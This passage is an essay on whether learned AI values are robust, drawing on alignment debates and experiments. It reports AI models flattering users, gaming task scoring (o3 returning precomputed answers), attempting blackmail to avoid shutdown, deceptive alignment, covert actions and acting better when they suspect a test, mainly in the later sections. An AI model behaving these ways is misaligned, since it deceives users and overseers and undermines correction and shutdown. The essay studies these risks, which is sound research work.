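A newer experiment with images produced a failure much like Yudkowsky's example of boredom. In *Flow-GRPO* (2025), Jie Liu, Gongye Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent on a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. They then trained it on a learned score of which pictures people prefer. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, different random inputs began to give nearly identical pictures, each of which scored well. The score rated pictures one at a time, so it did not reward variety, and the training removed variety that the original generator had.

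This is the best evidence against the comparison with faces that I would expect from present systems, because the generator originally had the component that went missing. Grace is right that learning from examples captures such components without anyone listing them, but later training on a narrower score can remove them.

The damage can also be subtle enough that the model is still released to the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that together may have caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. The model's answers were still fluent and looked sensible, unlike the noise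 that Olah and colleagues found.

### Staying close to the examples

The penalty in *Flow-GRPO* is a common remedy. Training maximizes the score minus β times a measure of how far the new model has drifted from the old one. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the model moves from its old behaviour toward high-scoring outputs.

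In the example of the million plans, suppose that the ordinary plans score about 0 and the ten bad ones score 20. The AI picks a bad plan about 0.15 percent of the time with β = 4 and more than 99.9 percent of the time with β = 1. The protection depends on how much the score overrates the bad plans, and the designers don't know how much that is.

A quantilizer avoids that dependence by picking at random from the top-scoring plans, say the top 1 percent, instead of taking the one with the highest score. In the example, the top 1 percent is 10,000 plans, including all ten bad ones, so the chance of picking a bad plan is one in 1,000, no matter how high the bad plans score. In general, picking at random from the top fraction q makes any kind of bad plan at most 1/q times as likely as picking at random from all the plans would. Whether one in 1,000 is acceptable depends on what a bad plan would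 do.

Both methods work because the learned score is most reliable on cases like those it was trained on, but they also hold the system back from good plans that are unusual. A critic in the LessWrong thread argued that most good futures would look very strange to us now, so a system that stays near the familiar could not reach them. As a test, the critic proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then using a classifier to steer it toward faces, and predicted nightmarish results, or none worth having. Another commenter pointed out that familiar plans are not always safe, since a person might well try to "build a powerful maximizer".

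A generator also has this problem if users ask it only for exceptional results. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* noted that sampling only from outcomes with an extremely high score amounts to maximizing. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰ random playthroughs of a video game gets past the first major enemy. A million random playthroughs will almost certainly include no such success, so a model trained on them learns nothing about what success looks like. If someone then asks it for a winning playthrough, the output depends on how the network happens to generalize beyond its training data.

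The defender of diffusion models proposed instead to keep retraining the judge as the planner improves. GAN training already does this, and it works for faces because there are plenty of real photographs to compare with. There are no such examples of plans better than any that people have made, and someone has to recognize the failures before the planner acts on them.

### Whether an AI has to maximize a score

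Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two alignment researchers, made this lack of examples central to their response to Grace. They accept that a learned utility function does little harm if its errors are always small. But they expect the function to be nearly perfect in situations that people understand and completely wrong elsewhere. Their example is an AI that tampers with all the sensors, so that everything looks fine to people when it isn't. A score learned from human approval could be accurate in most ordinary situations and still be very high in this one.

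Jenner and Treutlein say the generated faces show only that AI can produce more examples from an existing distribution. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance to learn from. With faces, the obvious way to go beyond existing examples would be to optimize against a face discriminator, but they note that the "faciest" image would then not be a face. They don't see how else the comparison could extend to superhuman systems. The work on robust classifiers somewhat weakens the claim about the "faciest" image, but it doesn't provide examples of superhuman performance. Jenner and Treutlein also allow that things might turn out fine in practice, because training probably won't produce an agent that tries to maximize its reward signal.

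Turner developed that possibility in late 2022 in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard. One child comes to care about working hard, while another comes to care about plans that his mental model of his mother would rate highly. The second child has a reason to look for a plan that the model rates too highly, and the better he gets at planning, the more likely he is to find one. The first child has no such reason, because exploiting an error in the model would not count as working hard. His values influence which plans he thinks of, and he isn't searching for whichever plan scores best, so his values don't have to give the right score to every conceivable plan.

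If Turner is right, Soares's test is too strict. A person can love their family without having a concept of family that would still pick out a real family after a search through every possible arrangement of matter, and an AI might be similar. But the first child still has to choose between plans. If he considers a hundred thousand of them and takes the one that appeals to him most, he will probably choose one whose appeal rests on a mistake, even though he wasn't looking for such a plan. In the table above, the risk depends on how many plans the AI compares, not on why it compares them. Turner's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that thinks of a few good plans and chooses among those, and weakest for one whose ability comes from a vast search.

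## Whether people can judge good outcomes and whether an AI would act on them

In the example of the million plans, the reader knows which ten are bad. The people who label training examples for a powerful AI would not know this. Erdil and Fernandez came to see this as a crucial difference between faces and values when they discussed Grace's 2022 text. If a picture looks like a human face to people, it is one for almost any purpose, but a plan can look excellent to everyone who examines it and still be terrible. Training on people's judgments may therefore teach an AI what looks good to them rather than what is good.

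One LessWrong commenter objected that people are not perfect at recognizing faces either, though they agree about faces much more than about good worlds. In the experiments on generated faces, participants could see that they were looking at faces but misjudged whether the person existed, which depends on something outside the picture. Most of what makes a plan good or bad is also outside the description that a judge sees.

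As before, U is the true value of a plan and V is the learned score. Let J be the rating people give the plan, from which the AI learns V. The AI's error is

V − U = (V − J) + (J − U).

Grace expects the gap d to fall with more data. More examples reduce V − J, the error in copying people's judgments, but not J − U, the error in the judgments themselves. More data is therefore enough for pictures of faces, where J and U hardly differ. It helps less when a system knows much more than its judges, and a search for high scores will favour the plans that people overrate.

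To fix the approach, Fernandez suggested that people rate descriptions of possible worlds and that the AI learn to give a high score only where they were confident that a world was good. Worlds that left them unsure or divided would score low. Erdil replied that people would need a very long time to judge even one world, and that a small change to the actual world can have enormous consequences. For example, changing the geometry of spacetime would affect chemistry. Fernandez said that such a world would score low because nobody would be sure what it was like. Erdil answered that an AI could also propose worlds about which people felt sure but were wrong, and Fernandez accepted this.

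### The diamond in the vault

The difficulty would largely disappear if people could get the AI to tell them what it knows about its own plans. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building whose AI protects a diamond from thieves. The AI works like this:

1. A prediction model takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
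2. People judge some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgments.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video should please people most.

Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might trap the thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and its predicted video would look just as good. Yet the prediction model must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards.

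So the engineers add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the prediction model's internal calculations to answer questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers, and hope it will answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A "direct translator" translates the prediction model's information into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the two would answer as follows.

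| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the cases they understand, and the two reporters give the same answers in those cases, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

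Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. They find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalize honestly, since translating information already in the prediction model may be the most natural way to answer. They do not show that the human simulator is more likely. They also doubt that adding cameras is enough, because a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools every camera.

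In 2021 they hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, or at least have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still working on how to state the problem, which they define formally with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show how an agent's decisions and the facts hidden from its users affect one another.

The diamond example doesn't involve a difficult value, since everyone knows what it means for a diamond to be in a room. Fernandez concluded that Grace's argument had moved the problem from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge. Erdil agreed that a solid solution to eliciting latent knowledge would come close to solving alignment, but he thought fragility still mattered, because a powerful optimizer might do irreparable damage before anyone noticed an error in its values. If Fernandez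 is right, Grace has weakened the traditional argument considerably, and opponents who still expect disaster need a different premise, one about what people can check.

### One bad face and one bad decision

Erdil's other objection was that good average performance puts no limit on the damage a rare mistake can do. He guessed that one or two in a million of the faces on This Person Does Not Exist would look very unrealistic. Such a face does no harm, and engineers can use it to improve the generator. Image generators work so well partly because people have seen them fail many times and corrected them. Nobody can improve a system this way if its first serious mistake is irreversible.

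He gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Its designers rewarded it only for winning, so it made pointless moves when it was far ahead, which doesn't help someone who wants to learn good play from it. It also played badly in artificial positions that never come up in real games. In Go, people can find such failures by playing with the program.

Fernandez was not very troubled by rare failures. Before reading Grace, he had thought that about 70 percent of superintelligent systems would aim at a world without value, so he would be much happier if only one attempt in a million went wrong. He saw a large difference between an AI with good aims that occasionally blundered and one whose every action served a terrible aim. Erdil answered that with many such systems each making many decisions, something would eventually go wrong.

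Fernandez's optimism is justified if the one-in-a-million chance of disaster covers everything a system ever does, but Erdil's worry is justified if it applies to each of a great many irreversible decisions. If each such decision has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, the risk is 0.1 percent for a thousand decisions, 9.5 percent for a hundred thousand, and 63 percent for a million. People can reduce n by keeping more decisions reversible.

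Erdil did not expect most failures to leave the future worthless. He thought it more likely that AI systems would usually do what people expected, but that some important human value would be distorted, causing great harm. His forecast was less extreme than the one Grace was arguing against.

### Cases that people have not thought about

The argument so far has assumed that plans have a true value which people may fail to see. In unfamiliar cases, people may not know what they value even when they have all the facts. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her life support. An AI that had learned to tell the living from the dead by looking at people in ancient Greece could not work out from those examples whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient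 Greece had to decide such a case, so the considerations that matter in it did not affect how anyone labelled the examples.

Faces present no close equivalent to this difficulty, because people can recognize a kind of face they have never seen before without a moral argument. A commenter on a later LessWrong debate suggested that people there used "human values" in two senses. Some meant what people say when asked about their values, which a language model can report, while others meant what people would conclude after a long process of idealized reflection, which nobody has observed.

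Soares thinks that a good future depends on much more than people's answers to ethical dilemmas. He would prefer an AI that aims at whatever people would endorse after careful reflection, so that nobody has to describe the result in advance. He warns that it matters whose reflection the AI follows, because small flaws in the AI's model of how humans reason could lead to very different conclusions.

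The Schiavo example is strongest against a system that learns only from labelled pictures. A language model also learns from centuries of moral argument, including arguments about cases that were new at the time. An ancient Greek who learned how life support works could have begun to reason about the Schiavo case, and a model that has learned how people reason might do the same. But people who reason carefully about such cases still disagree, so trainers would have no agreed answer to check the model's answer against.

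### Knowing and caring

Many critics of the faces argument think it addresses a problem nobody had. They say a superintelligent AI would obviously understand human values, just as it would understand chemistry, and the danger is that it would not care about them. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, titled a 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Grace's defenders reply that this leaves out timing. In early proposals, engineers would train a program to recognize what people value and then make the result the goal of a more powerful AI. That plan isn't helped if the AI comes to understand human values only after it has become too powerful to change. The defenders say that early writers doubted whether a program could learn the values soon enough.

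*Magical Categories* offers a fair test because it attacks a proposal of this kind that also involves faces. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky predicted that the more intelligent machines would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard protested that a superintelligence would recognize happiness better than people do and would not mistake tiny pictures for it.

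In reply, Yudkowsky points out that the training examples do not determine which concept a program learns. If smiles are marked as positive and frowns, cats and boats as negative, a concept that includes microscopic smiley faces fits the examples as well as one that excludes them. Even for black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into two groups. The concept learned therefore depends mostly on how the program generalizes.

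The same numbers apply to human faces, and networks learned to draw those anyway. So the number of possible concepts is no obstacle if networks tend to generalize roughly as people do. Grace's example counts against the 2008 essay on this point, but it is weaker against the case of the microscopic smiley face, which is unlike anything in the training examples.

Yudkowsky also writes that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning conveying the boundaries of concepts like "good". (Friendly AI is his term for AI that is safe and beneficial.) He contrasts this with the beginner's idea that the problem is to force an AI to act against its own desires. So the defenders are right that in 2008 he treated teaching an AI what "good" means as a central difficulty. But the essay does not say that a superintelligence would be unable to understand people. It also ends with an example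 in which an AI learns to care about exactly what Hibbard taught it, but he taught it the wrong thing. The AI learns exactly which expressions count as smiles, pleases its programmers while it is weak, and later wires people's faces into permanent smiles and copies them.

Yudkowsky has since added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of his early essays. In it, he denies ever having argued that a superintelligence would find human values hard to understand or predict. He says the complexity of values matters because it complicates what people need an AI to want.

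### Barnett's essay and the replies

Matthew Barnett reopened the dispute in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He separates three achievements that the two sides often ran together:

- an AI understands human values somewhere inside itself;
- people have a function that they can ask how good an outcome is, and it answers about as well as a person would;
- an AI cares about making that function's value high.

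Barnett agrees that Yudkowsky and his colleagues always expected AI to understand human values. He argues that they also expected the function to be hard to build, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's main language model at the time, came close to providing it. As evidence of the earlier view, he quotes a 2017 talk by Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about. GPT-4 generally did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concludes that one part of the problem turned out easier than expected, but he does not claim that GPT-4 cared about human value.

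Yudkowsky replied that GPT-4's progress was in prediction, which he had always considered the easier problem. He suggested that counting it as progress on getting an AI to want the right things was like being encouraged about a perpetual motion machine because someone had made better ball bearings. One commenter summed up Barnett's case by saying that a very short program can now ask GPT-4 what is good. Another replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered, which would not solve any part of the alignment problem. Someone else thought this comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all of the AI's knowledge.

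Bensinger gave a reason to expect that making an AI care about good outcomes is harder than making it recognize them. False beliefs lead an AI to make bad predictions, which reveal the error, but an AI with bad values can predict just as well as one with good values. His opponent answered that trainers can penalize bad conduct as easily as false statements. For example, someone who teaches a model never to lie can then correct it for refusing to lie to Nazis, and so teach it finer distinctions. This is a good answer when trainers can see the conduct and judge it correctly, but it does not cover the SmartVault case, where they see a faked picture.

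Barnett's evidence supports Grace's view that AI can learn values. Face generators provide little evidence about whether an AI would act on those values, because a face generator has no separate goal that might lead it to draw something else. Training selects for the pictures it produces, so it learns what faces look like by learning to draw them.

### Grace's exception

Grace excludes deceptive alignment from her claim that an AI's values may end up close to human ones. She calls a deceptive system a "misaligned mesaoptimizer". Such a system understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to pursue its own. She does not estimate how likely deceptive alignment is.

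The exception is large because good behaviour in training is no evidence against it. Bensinger's example was an AI that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible but believes its best strategy for now is to produce the diamonds its programmers want. It would produce them as reliably as an AI that really valued diamonds. Building on this, another commenter argued that almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to behave well during training, while only a few goals match human values. Better knowledge of the world makes human values easier for training to pick out, but it does the same for the other goals.

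How much weight this deserves depends on how training selects among goals that produce the same behaviour. Random selection would almost certainly produce deceptive systems, but training doesn't select at random. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, or even be lying about its motives, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalizes in the ordinary way, as a person's would. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith considers the fear that training produces a tangle of alien drives that merely happen to earn high rewards. He takes this concern seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do. One reason for doubt is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before their behaviour is rewarded, so they already have human concepts that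 their motives could build on.

### What models knew and what they did

Experiments show that a model can correctly identify what people want and still do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On one set of difficult research tasks, o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 percent. In one attempt, it was supposed to write a faster program but instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, however, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that o3 might have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see how they were scored.

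These results support the critics' distinction, but they do not show that o3 was pursuing a hidden long-term goal. Training had rewarded high scores, and o3 obtained them in ways it could identify as unwanted.

Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested a more serious conflict in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Some models attempted blackmail after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical.

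The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a variation that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. We might expect this worrying pattern from a system that behaves well only under observation, but it could have other causes, because the model sorted the runs itself and may have reasoned differently in the two groups.

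The best evidence for the defenders comes from an attempt to make models act on principles they could already read and explain. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then looked for covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, in 26 tests that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. A fairly direct kind of training made both models follow the principles far more often, even in situations it had not covered.

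Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing that they were being tested. The researchers found that the models often mentioned this possibility in their written reasoning, and that they took covert actions less often when they believed they were being tested and more often when they did not.
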